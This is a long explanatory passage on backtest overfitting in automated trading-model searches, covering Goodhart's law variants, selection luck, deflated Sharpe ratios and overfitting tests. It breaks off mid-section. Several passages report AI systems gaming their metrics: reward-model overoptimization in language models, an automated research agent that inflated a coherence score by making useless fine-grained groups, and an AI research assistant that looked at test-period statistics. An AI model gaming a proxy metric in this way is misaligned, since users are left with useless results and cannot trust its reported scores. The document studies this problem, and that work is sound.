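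Charging a fixed percentage for each trade doesn't capture this. The engine comparison's standard case allowed 0.03% for price impact, however large the order. Yin and colleagues regard the restriction to proportional costs as the most urgent limitation. When a search charges large and small companies the same percentage, it will tend to favour patterns in small, rarely traded shares. These patterns may look profitable partly because nobody could put much money into them.

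Other investors can have the same effect. If many people run similar searches on the same public prices and rank the results by the same ratio, they may well end up with similar models. Their purchases then push up the price before they have all finished buying. This crowding shrinks the profit even if each investor trades only small amounts. It can also add a risk that was not in the backtest. If one large investor has to sell, the falling prices cause losses for the others, some of whom may then have to sell too.

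Competition may not remove all of a strategy's profit. Getmansky and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz that markets can't be perfectly efficient, because nobody would then have a reason to pay for information. Some of the return may also be compensation for risk, which investors will still demand even if everyone knows about the strategy. A pattern found by a search could therefore remain profitable, but probably less than in the backtest.

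Price impact and crowding match Goodhart's original observation more closely than selection luck does, because they weaken a real relation between the model's predictions and later prices.

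## When does more searching make the true result worse?

A winning model can fall short of its backtest and still be the best of the candidates searched. In that case, a larger search would still have found a better model on average. But if the winner's true result falls as the search grows, the investor would have done better to stop early, even though the backtest score kept rising. Ordinary selection luck can't cause this fall, but other errors can, such as a flaw in the backtest that happens to benefit a few candidates.

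### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can stop the proxy from tracking the goal. It describes a "regulator" who can't observe the goal and so accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. In a model search, the user is the regulator and the candidate models are the options.

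*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is the true value plus a random error, a candidate with a very high score has probably been lucky as well as good, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. This closely matches selection luck, except that the definition assumes some candidates really are better than others. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this failure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Both are right, because a user who knows how noisy the scores are can work out what to expect from the winner, but can't tell from that calculation which candidate was truly the best.

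*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. Among models with Sharpe ratios between 0 and 1, a higher ratio is some evidence of a better model. A ratio above 5 over five years is more likely to come from hidden crash risk, stale prices or leaked data than from a better model. Sometimes the relation was only a simplification, like the fixed charge for price impact, which is least accurate for the small companies that a search tends to select. In other cases the relation changes at a boundary, such as the highest wind speed a gauge can measure.

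Manheim and Garrabrant call the boundary case a "change in regime", which is confusing because in finance the phrase usually means that the market has changed over time. A pattern that stops working after the design window isn't extremal Goodhart if it would have stopped whatever the search had selected. Extremal Goodhart is also a loose fit because a flaw needn't produce an extreme score. The leak that reveals the direction of one day in ten raises a useless model's Sharpe ratio only to about 1.6, which an ordinary model could reach by luck.

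*Causal* Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene in the system. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, an investor's orders can move prices. Choosing among simulations of past prices doesn't move them, so the damage starts only when the investor trades, and it depends on the size of the orders rather than the number of trials. A subtype called metric manipulation can affect the backtest itself. Smoothing monthly returns raises the Sharpe ratio without improving the strategy, just as a teacher who alters test marks raises the average without teaching the students anything.

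*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, such as the student who cut his volatility to climb a trading contest's ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The label doesn't fit an AutoML search, because its only goal is the metric its user gave it. Crowding is a borderline case, because the other investors reduce the profit but aren't trying to influence anyone's metric.

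### A search that only disappoints

An invented example shows the effect of noise alone. Suppose the candidates are independent and their true Sharpe ratios are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each candidate's score comes from a five-year backtest, which adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.45. The error is unrelated to the true Sharpe ratio, so the variance of the scores is 0.3² + 0.45² = 0.2925, and their standard deviation is 0.541. By the expected-maximum formula, the best of 100 scores should be 2.53 standard deviations above the average, at 2.53 × 0.541 = 1.37.

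To find how much of this is skill, we need the average true ratio of models with a given score. When skill and error are both normal, this average rises in a straight line with the score. The slope is the covariance of true ratio and score, divided by the variance of the scores. The error is unrelated to skill and adds nothing to the covariance, which is therefore just the variance of the true ratios:

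shrinkage factor = 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.45²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.2925 = 0.308

The winner's expected true ratio is 0.308 × 1.37 = 0.42, and the remaining 0.95 of its measured ratio is luck. A user who could see the true ratios would have found a model with a true ratio of 2.53 × 0.3 = 0.76.

The true result is, on average, the same fraction of every score, so a higher score always means a better model on average. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 raises the winner's score from 1.76 to 2.09 and its true result from 0.54 to 0.64. The gap between the two widens, but more searching still improves the true result.

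*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same formula for a search among a language model's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that if this kind of noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments true quality eventually fell, so there must have been another problem.

### Adding a few exploits

Now suppose that 1% of the candidates are exploits, models that score well because of a flaw in the ratio or the backtest. Each scores 3 but truly delivers −0.5. (These numbers are illustrative.) An ordinary candidate has about a one in 70 million chance of scoring 3, so an exploit wins whenever the search tries one.

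The chance that 100 trials include no exploit is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. In that case the winner delivers 0.42 on average, as before. Otherwise it delivers −0.5:

expected true ratio = 0.366 × 0.42 + 0.634 × (−0.5) = 0.154 − 0.317 = −0.16

| Trials | True ratio without exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average score with exploits | Expected true ratio with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
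| 10 | 0.26 | 9.6% | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 63% | 2.40 | −0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | over 99.99% | 3.00 | −0.50 |

The expected true ratio peaks at around ten trials and turns negative at just under 60, while the score keeps rising. If only 0.1% of candidates were exploits, the peak would come later, at around 70 trials, but the expected true ratio after 1,000 trials would still be −0.12.

In this example, a user could avoid the exploits by rejecting every score above 2.5. Real exploits may be harder to spot, because many would score no higher than an ordinary model that did well by chance.

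Automated searches find exploits that nobody planted. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent tuning a system that sorted items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent found it could raise the coherence score by making more and finer groups, until the deepest levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another metric, but in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once. They concluded that the criteria conflicted, so more tuning wouldn't have helped.

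*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a related result "Goldilocks' Law". An imperfect proxy can be useful to an agent with limited capabilities even if a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe by maximising it. In the trading example, the same proxy is useful with ten trials but harmful with 1,000.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The exploits amount to a small chance of a very large error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study large errors more generally. They write the score as the true value plus an independent error, and ask what happens to the average true value of candidates above a threshold as the threshold rises. (This corresponds to picking at random among good candidates, rather than taking the best.)

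The effect of more searching depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows indefinitely. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, this average falls back to the average for all candidates, which is no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

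When errors are light-tailed, a very high score usually reflects some skill as well as error, because huge errors are so rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the score is most likely the result of a single huge error, which is unrelated to skill. The table shows the average true ratio at three scores, keeping the standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.45. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is shaped much like a normal distribution but produces extreme values far more often.

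| Score | True ratio, normal errors | True ratio, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.09 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a model that scores 4 is probably worse than one that scores 1, but still slightly better than a random pick. If errors are independent of the models' true values, searching may achieve nothing, but it can't make the winner worse than average. If the exploits in the earlier example broke even on average, the expected true ratio would be 0.24 after 10 trials, 0.15 after 100 and about zero after 1,000. In that example it falls to −0.5 only because the exploits lose money. Their errors are therefore not independent of their true values, and Kwa and colleagues' theorems about thresholds don't cover them.

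El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimising does harm. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the true values have a heavier tail than the errors and optimisation remains useful. In trading, that would require a few models whose true Sharpe ratios are enormous, and competition makes such ratios unlikely to last.

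Daily returns have heavy tails, but a five-year Sharpe ratio averages about 1,260 of them, which brings its error much closer to a normal distribution. Under a normal distribution, a model without skill is more than 3,000 times as likely to score above 1 as above 2. When the ratio is computed from only three trades, a model without skill is only about four times as likely to score above 10 as above 20. A search that includes both models that trade often and models that hardly trade will therefore get its most extreme scores from the ones that hardly trade.

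### Measurements with language models

Nobody seems to have measured the full curve of true results against search size for trading models, but researchers have done so for language models. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, much as an AutoML search picks the model with the best backtest.

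Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They could then select answers by the proxy's score and check what the gold model thought of them. The gold score first rose and then fell, following this formula:

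gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers. It grows slowly, from 1.9 at n = 100 to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gold score peaks when d = α ÷ (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they then tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

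"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds for ordinary cases fails at extremes. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, even though extremely long ones are not. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. The decline was also gradual. If the gold score peaks at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that it returns to its starting level only at about 50 billion. In the exploit example, by contrast, the gain disappears before 60 trials.

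Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models had heavy tails. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, more selection should keep helping. Gao and colleagues saw a decline in the models they tested, so one of these assumptions probably failed there. Kwa and colleagues think independence does not hold in practice.

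Later studies fill in the conditions for a decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible paths for true quality as selection intensifies. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same four paths for questions with right and wrong answers. In small searches, what matters is whether a right answer usually outscores a wrong one. In large searches, it is which group produces the more extreme scores. If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The wrong answers catch up at roughly:

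n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For instance, sound trading models might score 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, while flawed ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The formula gives exp(0.09 ÷ 0.02), or about 90 trials. If the flawed models' standard deviation were 0.7, it would give only about 3 trials. Yano and colleagues present this as a rough crossover point, not the best place to stop. The formula also doesn't account for how common the flawed models are.

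The exploit example doesn't quite fit their scheme, which counts only whether the choice is right or wrong. In the example, the chance of picking a sound model falls from the start. It is 99% with one trial, 90% with ten and 37% with 100. The expected Sharpe ratio rises at first only because some sound models are better than others.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined the effect of training data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe with a clean formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched among up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score along the way. This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the proportion were exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons,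 a 500-fold increase, would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the amount of data determine how hard to optimise, because too little optimisation misses improvements and too much risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They compare the process to choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution using noisy feedback, which is very close to the shrinkage example.

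### Which conditions a market search meets

A search that ranks backtests also picks the highest of many noisy scores, and the metric stays fixed while the search runs. Ordinary estimation errors are close to normal and unrelated to skill, so the shrinkage example describes them fairly well. The exploits don't meet these conditions. For instance, the same trades produce both the crash-prone strategy's high score and its expected loss.

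Trading models also aren't independent draws, which can lower or raise the chance of finding an exploit. If the candidates come in families of ten near-copies that share the same flaws, 100 trials are equivalent to ten independent ones, and the chance falls from 63% to about 10%. But a Bayesian or evolutionary search may increasingly pick candidates that share a flaw. If exploits make up 1% of the first 20 candidates and 10% of the next 80, the chance rises from 63% to about 99.98%.

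The biggest difference is that Gao and colleagues could look up the gold score for any answer, while an investor has to estimate a model's true ratio from later returns. It takes nearly five years of held-out data for the gap between an ordinary winner with a true ratio of 0.42 and an exploit at −0.5 to reach two standard errors. Even then, the test fails if the exploit relies on a leak that also affects the held-out years. To find the number of trials at which the true result peaks, the investor would have to repeat the search on many separate market histories, but only one exists.

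## Can the winner's score be corrected after the search?

A user who knows how many models a search tried can estimate how much of the winner's Sharpe ratio luck would explain, and check whether anything is left. Other corrections need the daily returns of every candidate, or data that the search did not use. These methods can control for selection luck if the records are complete, but they also reject many good strategies, and none can correct for leakage in the backtest.

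### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado designed the deflated Sharpe ratio to correct for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Despite its name, it is a probability:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of daily returns, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. SR₀ is the luck threshold, the expected best ratio among N trials without skill. It is calculated with the expected-maximum formula, using the standard deviation of the trials' ratios instead of the theoretical standard error. γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative if the extreme returns are mostly losses. γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are more common.

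Suppose the best of 100 independent trials over five years has an annualised ratio of 1.5. The luck threshold is 1.13, so the winner exceeds it by 0.37, or 0.83 standard errors. The deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.83), or 0.80. If the user had tried only this one strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the result 0.9996. (The formula itself breaks down for a single trial, so software has to treat that case separately.)

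Skewness and kurtosis usually matter less than the number of trials when the data are daily. A skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, both severe, would lower the 0.80 to 0.77. The formula also takes both numbers from the backtest. A crash-prone strategy with no crash in its record shows no unusual skewness, so the correction has no effect on it.

Users usually require a deflated ratio of at least 0.95, which is much stricter than allowing a 5% risk of approving a lucky winner. In the example, the winner would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.87, and only about one in 670 searches of 100 independent trials without skill would find one that high. A threshold with a 5% risk would be 1.47, which the winner's 1.5 would have passed. The test is stricter because the formula adds a margin for error to a threshold that already allows for the search.

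The number of trials is the hardest input to get right, because people who publish backtests rarely report it. Even a complete count makes the test too strict if it treats near-copies as full trials, since they add little chance of a high score by luck. Real differences in skill among the candidates also raise the threshold the winner must pass, because they widen the spread of the Sharpe ratios.

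### Splitting the data into blocks

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a measure of the same name that needs no estimate of the number of independent trials. It is how often the best candidate on one half of the data does worse than the median candidate on the other half.

The procedure cuts the design window into an even number of blocks and uses half of them to choose a winner and the rest to check it. It repeats this for every possible way of dividing the blocks. A toy example with three candidates and four blocks has six possible divisions. The returns are in per cent, and for simplicity the candidates are ranked by total return instead of the Sharpe ratio:

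| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +5 | −3 | −4 | +6 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| C | −2 | −1 | +2 | +4 | +3 |

If we choose on blocks 1 and 2, A wins easily but comes last on blocks 3 and 4. A also wins on blocks 1 and 3 and comes last on the other two. C wins if we choose on blocks 3 and 4 or on blocks 2 and 4, and both times it comes last on the other two blocks. The winner stays ahead only if we choose on blocks 1 and 4 or on blocks 2 and 3. It falls below the median in four of the six divisions, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%.

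A real calculation uses more blocks. The *pbo* function in the open-source library fynance uses 16 by default, which gives 12,870 divisions. For each division, it computes the winner's relative rank r on the checking half, where a value near 1 is best, and then the logit, λ = ln[r ÷ (1 − r)], which is negative when the winner is below the median.

If no candidate has any skill, the result averages about 50%, because past rank does not predict future rank. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* teaches students to reject a search if the result exceeds 5%, a limit it attributes to Bailey and colleagues.

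The measure tests whether choosing by score was better than picking a typical candidate, not whether the winner makes money. If all the candidates are near-copies of one excellent strategy, the probability could be 50% even though any of them would be a good investment. If all but one lose money, the probability could be very low even though the exception earns almost nothing.

The blocks also have to contain returns on data that the models didn't train on, because a model that has memorised its training data looks good in every block and passes easily. All the blocks come from the same design window, so a strategy that was lucky throughout those years can also look consistent.

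### The Reality Check and Hansen's test

Data snooping means using the same data to choose a model and to judge it. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. His test checks whether the best model beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain, given all the models the researcher tried.

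To run the test, the researcher subtracts the benchmark's return from each candidate's return on every day and averages the differences. The highest average is the result to test. A computer then builds artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random from the real history, using the same days for every candidate. In each artificial history, it calculates every candidate's new average, subtracts that candidate's real average to remove any true advantage, and records the highest result. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which this result is at least as high as the highest real average.

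Each resampling uses the same days for every candidate, so near-copies rise and fall together. The test therefore accounts for their similarity, and the researcher does not need to estimate how many trials were independent. Drawing blocks instead of single days preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring days. But the researcher must keep the daily returns of every candidate, including those the search discarded early, and thousands of resamplings can take a lot of computing.

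White's test can also lose power when the list contains volatile or very poor candidates. Suppose a good strategy beat the benchmark by 12% a year over five years, with a volatility of 10%. Its standard error is 4.5%, and its p-value when tested alone is about 0.4%. If the list also includes one useless candidate with a volatility of 40%, that candidate's standard error is 17.9%. It reaches 12% by luck in about a quarter of the artificial histories, which raises the good strategy's p-value to about 25%.

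Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each candidate's average by its standard error. In the example, the p-value falls back to about 0.7%. His test also largely ignores candidates that were clearly worse than the benchmark, whereas White's treats them as if they equalled it. Adding hundreds of poor models to a search therefore makes a good one harder to detect with White's test than with Hansen's.

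Both tests, as described here, treat the models as fixed. In an AutoML search, each model is estimated from limited data and would have come out differently on other historical data. Corradi and Swanson (2011), in *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, review versions that allow for this estimation error.

### Validating in time order

A user can test the winner on later data instead of correcting its score from the design window, but training examples near the end of that window can overlap the later data. If a model predicts returns over the next five trading days and the design window ends on a Friday, Thursday's training example already includes returns from four days of the following week.

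Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, took two precautions against this in a study of models that trade on company news. They used a prediction only if its horizon ended within its own period, and they skipped the first five trading days of each evaluation period. They trained on data from July 2024 to June 2025, used the next two quarters to choose among models and settings, and tested the result on data from January to July 2026.

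Gaps stop information from leaking across a boundary, but they don't reduce selection luck, so the user still needs a held-out window.

*AutoQuant* (Deng, 2025), a system for tuning cryptocurrency strategies, sets aside two such periods. A Bayesian search first ranks candidates by their return on training data. The best candidates then go through a second screening on training and validation data together, under several assumptions about trading costs. Only the final choice runs on the two remaining periods. The second screening didn't reliably increase returns, but more often led to a strategy with smaller losses along the way. Because it reuses the training data, some of the luck from the first stage probably carries over.

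Bailey and colleagues think that holding data back is a poor safeguard for backtests. Researchers may already have used the held-out data or remember what markets did in those years. A short held-out window gives inconclusive results, and lengthening it leaves less data for the search, often removing the most recent and relevant. They cite advice against holding back any data when the sample has fewer than 1,000 observations, which is almost 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

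The further objection that a held-out test ignores the number of trials matters only if the user tests more than one winner on the same held-out window.

### One search under several corrections

*What survives honest evaluation?* applied most of these methods to searches run by language models. It is a preprint by Eray Gençay about one system, which he built himself. The language model could only assemble strategies from approved features and rules, none of which used future prices, and the system recorded every backtest.

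In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading shares in large American companies, and 99 of the strategies were valid. The comparison strategies brought the total in the ledger to 102 trials. The design window was 2017–2021 and the held-out window was 2022–2025. The backtests charged for commissions, price impact and borrowing shares to sell short.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design window | Held-out window | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
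|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 102 trials | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Equal amounts of the eligible shares | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Planted strategy that saw the next day's returns | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |

(The deflated figures for the two passive holdings treat each as a single trial, because nobody searched for them.)

The winning strategy bet against recent price moves and used trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 was higher than that of either passive holding. The luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, and the winner exceeded it by 0.48, or 1.07 standard errors for five years of data. This corresponds to a probability of 0.86, below the required 0.95. In the four-year held-out window, the strategy gained 4.7%, while an equally weighted portfolio of the eligible shares gained 40.8%.

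The rejection was closer than it looks. The 99 valid proposals used only 22 distinct combinations of features. If we count 22 trials instead of 102 and keep the spread of ratios the same, the threshold falls to about 0.93 and the deflated ratio rises to about 0.96, enough to pass. Even with 102 independent trials, luck alone would produce a best ratio as high as 1.69 in only about 1–2% of searches. The held-out result is disappointing but inconclusive, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 1.14.

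Gençay ran several other searches, and none produced a strategy that he could certify:

| Search | Trials | Design window | Held-out window | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, main experiment | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, one proposal with refined settings | 21 | −0.80 | −0.75 | 0.001 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 80 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 51% |
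| GPT-4.1, five repeats | 18 each | not given | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | not given |
| Search across 39 funds | 20 | 0.37 | −0.23 | not given | 80% |

Gençay argues that the searches failed in three ways, each needing a different test to detect. The five repeats all made money in the held-out window, so someone looking only at later profits might have accepted them. They failed the deflated Sharpe ratio test because their scores in the design window were no better than luck could explain. In the search across 39 funds, the probability of overfitting was already 80% before anyone looked at the held-out data, where the winner then lost money. For the main experiment's winner, that probability was only 1%. He says this winner kept its rank because most of the other candidates were losing money, and that only the held-out window showed how little it earned.

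The three measures assess different things, but these results don't show that each one detects a problem the others miss. The main winner had already failed the deflated ratio test, with a score of 0.86. The four winners with a reported probability of overfitting all did badly in the held-out window, whether that probability was 1%, 11%, 51% or 80%, so these results are little evidence that the probability distinguishes good searches from bad ones. The five repeats are also less informative than they appear, since three of them found nearly the same strategy, and their held-out ratios were about the same as those of the passive holdings.

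No statistical correction rejected the planted strategy. It used the next day's returns in both windows, so its score was far too high to be luck, and it did even better on the held-out data. Gençay therefore thinks the software must make leakage impossible, and suggests that anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio should suspect the data.

A smaller leak would be harder to notice. The earlier example, a leak that reveals the direction of one day in ten, produces an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. After 100 trials, its deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.85 with five years of data and 0.99 with ten. More data makes the leak look more convincing because the false advantage persists throughout the sample.

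To check that a strategy could pass his tests at all, Gençay ran a longer experiment on 39 funds that held shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin. He called a strategy certified if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio in the held-out window, 2017–2025, excluded zero. An S&P 500 fund passed with a ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.24 to 1.53. Equal holdings of all 39 funds also passed, with a ratio of 0.71. A strategy with random holdings earned 23% over the nine years but narrowly failed.

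The study therefore shows that an investment that gained from rising markets can pass the tests. It doesn't show that a skilled strategy found by a search would pass, because none was planted for the search to find. The study also used a current list of companies, which would normally make the active strategies look better, so their failure is a little more convincing.

### A ledger of 545 trials

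A human trader's trials are much harder to count. Gençay also tested his own system for trading gold and treated it as a single trial because he had fixed its rules before the experiment. The system gained 34% in the design window, then lost 13% over nine years in which gold more than tripled. That count presumably leaves out any versions he tried while developing the system.

Dehkordi and colleagues kept a much fuller record, which included every choice of news filter, model, baseline and trading strategy they evaluated. It held 545 such choices when they tested the planned strategies. They fixed the analysis in advance and recorded a cryptographic hash of it, so that nobody could change it unnoticed. The test outcomes stayed locked until they had done this, and the software logged every access.

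Many of their trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so they used the theoretical standard error in the formula for the luck threshold. With 545 trials and 139 trading days, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.2 annualised. The highest deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.024. It belonged to a strategy that traded very few shares and had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs, while the other main strategies lost money.

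A strategy would have needed an annualised Sharpe ratio of more than 6 to pass, so the test had almost no chance of approving a realistic one. It was probably too strict, because much of the selection took place on earlier data and couldn't have inflated the results from the locked period. But even without any correction for the number of trials, the best strategy would still have failed, with a score of about 0.87 against the required 0.95.

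After opening the test data, the researchers looked for conditions under which the models' predictions might work better, and the ledger grew to 1,620 trials. They tried 75 combinations of model and condition on the two validation quarters and kept the eight that did well in both. On the test data, five of the eight results changed sign and the other three were small. Trading versions had reached Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in one validation quarter, which is about the highest we would expect among 1,000 independent strategies without skill over 59 trading days.

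Even this ledger may be incomplete, since it covers only what the researchers entered. They disclose that their AI research assistant had looked at two statistics from the test period before they designed these follow-up analyses, and that this influenced the design.

### How many years a real strategy needs

The power of a test is its chance of approving a strategy that works. For a single strategy, the expected t-statistic is the true Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs (2 ÷ 0.6)² = 11.1 years of data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. With that much data, it has about a 50% chance of passing a threshold of 2, because its measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

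| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of t ≥ 2 | Years for an 80% chance | Years for a 50% chance of passing deflation after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last column applies to one particular candidate, whose score has to exceed 4.2 standard errors. Of these, 2.5 allow for the expected luck of the search and the rest is a margin for error. If a search includes several good candidates, it is more likely that at least one of them will pass.

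A well-known strategy in Gençay's longer experiment shows how hard such a test is to pass. The strategy bought whichever funds had been rising, stayed out of the others, and gained 55% over nine held-out years. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.49, so the t-statistic was only about 1.5. Gençay points out that failing the test isn't evidence that a strategy has no skill. A firm that makes thousands of trades a day can gather enough evidence within months, but only if its trades together have a very high true Sharpe ratio.

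### What the corrections cost

Nobody knows which real strategies have skill, so it is hard to measure how many good ones a correction rejects. Zheng (2026) avoided this problem in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* by simulating 40 candidates and giving five of them a constant true advantage. He then compared two ways of choosing. The first took the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio over 322 training days. The second added a gate and chose nothing unless a candidate passed four tests. The most important test was a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. The others required steadiness across four sub-periods, a positive average without the five best days, and a large enough sample.

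The results below come from 400 simulated searches at each strength, using the average daily returns of 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds as the market. The first column gives the expected t-statistic of a planted strategy:

| Strength (t) | Highest score is a real strategy | Gate approves a real strategy | Highest score is a false one | Gate approves a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61% | 1% | 39% | 0% |
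| 1.5 | 81% | 7% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 99.7% | 98% | 0.3% | 0% |

The gate nearly eliminated false choices, but at a strength of 1.5 it also rejected most of the real ones. Zheng concludes that the gate is useful below a strength of about 2.5 and has only drawbacks above it. Over 322 days, a t-statistic of 2.5 corresponds to an annualised ratio of about 2.2. Few real strategies have a ratio that high, so most searches probably fall in the range where the choice is difficult.

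Much of the failure to approve real strategies comes from the strictness of the 0.95 rule. With 40 trials, a candidate has to reach about 3.8 standard errors. At a strength of 2.5, each real strategy has a 9% chance of reaching that threshold, and the chance that at least one of five does is 39%, as in the table. A test with a true 5% risk of approving a lucky candidate would require only 3.0 standard errors. By the same calculation, it would approve a real strategy in about 84% of searches.

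The benefit is less certain for very weak strategies. Zheng writes that the gate reduced false discoveries to zero in a second set of simulations with independent random returns, but his table shows that 40% of the approved strategies were false at the weakest setting, compared with 59% without the gate. The gate approved only about seven strategies in 400 searches at that setting, too few to establish a difference. At the next setting, none of the roughly 19 strategies it approved was false, compared with 24% without the gate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

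A gate can also fail because it measures the wrong return. When Zheng applied his tests to total returns instead of returns above the market's, the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every real strategy, even at a strength of 4. The market's daily volatility was about three times that of the strategies' own returns, so it hid their advantage, and a user would have seen only that the search found nothing.

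Zheng also cites a composite grade that combines several of these statistics, including the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of overfitting. In a planned test on real markets, the grade's correlation with later performance was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. A low correlation is hard to avoid when later returns are noisy, but the grade's creators don't claim to have shown that it predicts anything.

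Whether a gate is worth using depends on how much worse a bad investment is than a missed good one, which Zheng doesn't model. His figures allow a rough estimate. At a strength of 1.5, the gate gives up 74 good choices in every 100 searches to avoid about 19 bad ones, so it is worth using only if a bad choice loses more than four times what a good one earns. At a strength of 2.5, the threshold is about 30 times. These estimates assume that one candidate in eight is good. If good candidates are rarer, the search will make more bad choices and the gate will be more useful.

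## What happens when the correction becomes part of the search?

Researchers normally apply a luck threshold after the search has picked its winner. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, moved it inside the search. His software recalculates the threshold, or "bar", after every trial and accepts a new candidate only if it beats both the bar and the best candidate so far. This could avoid many useless trials. But the bar is calculated from the trials, which the search chooses, so a search can lower its own bar by trying mediocre strategies.

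### How mediocre trials lower the bar

The bar has the same two factors as the threshold in the deflated Sharpe ratio:

bar = spread × K(N)

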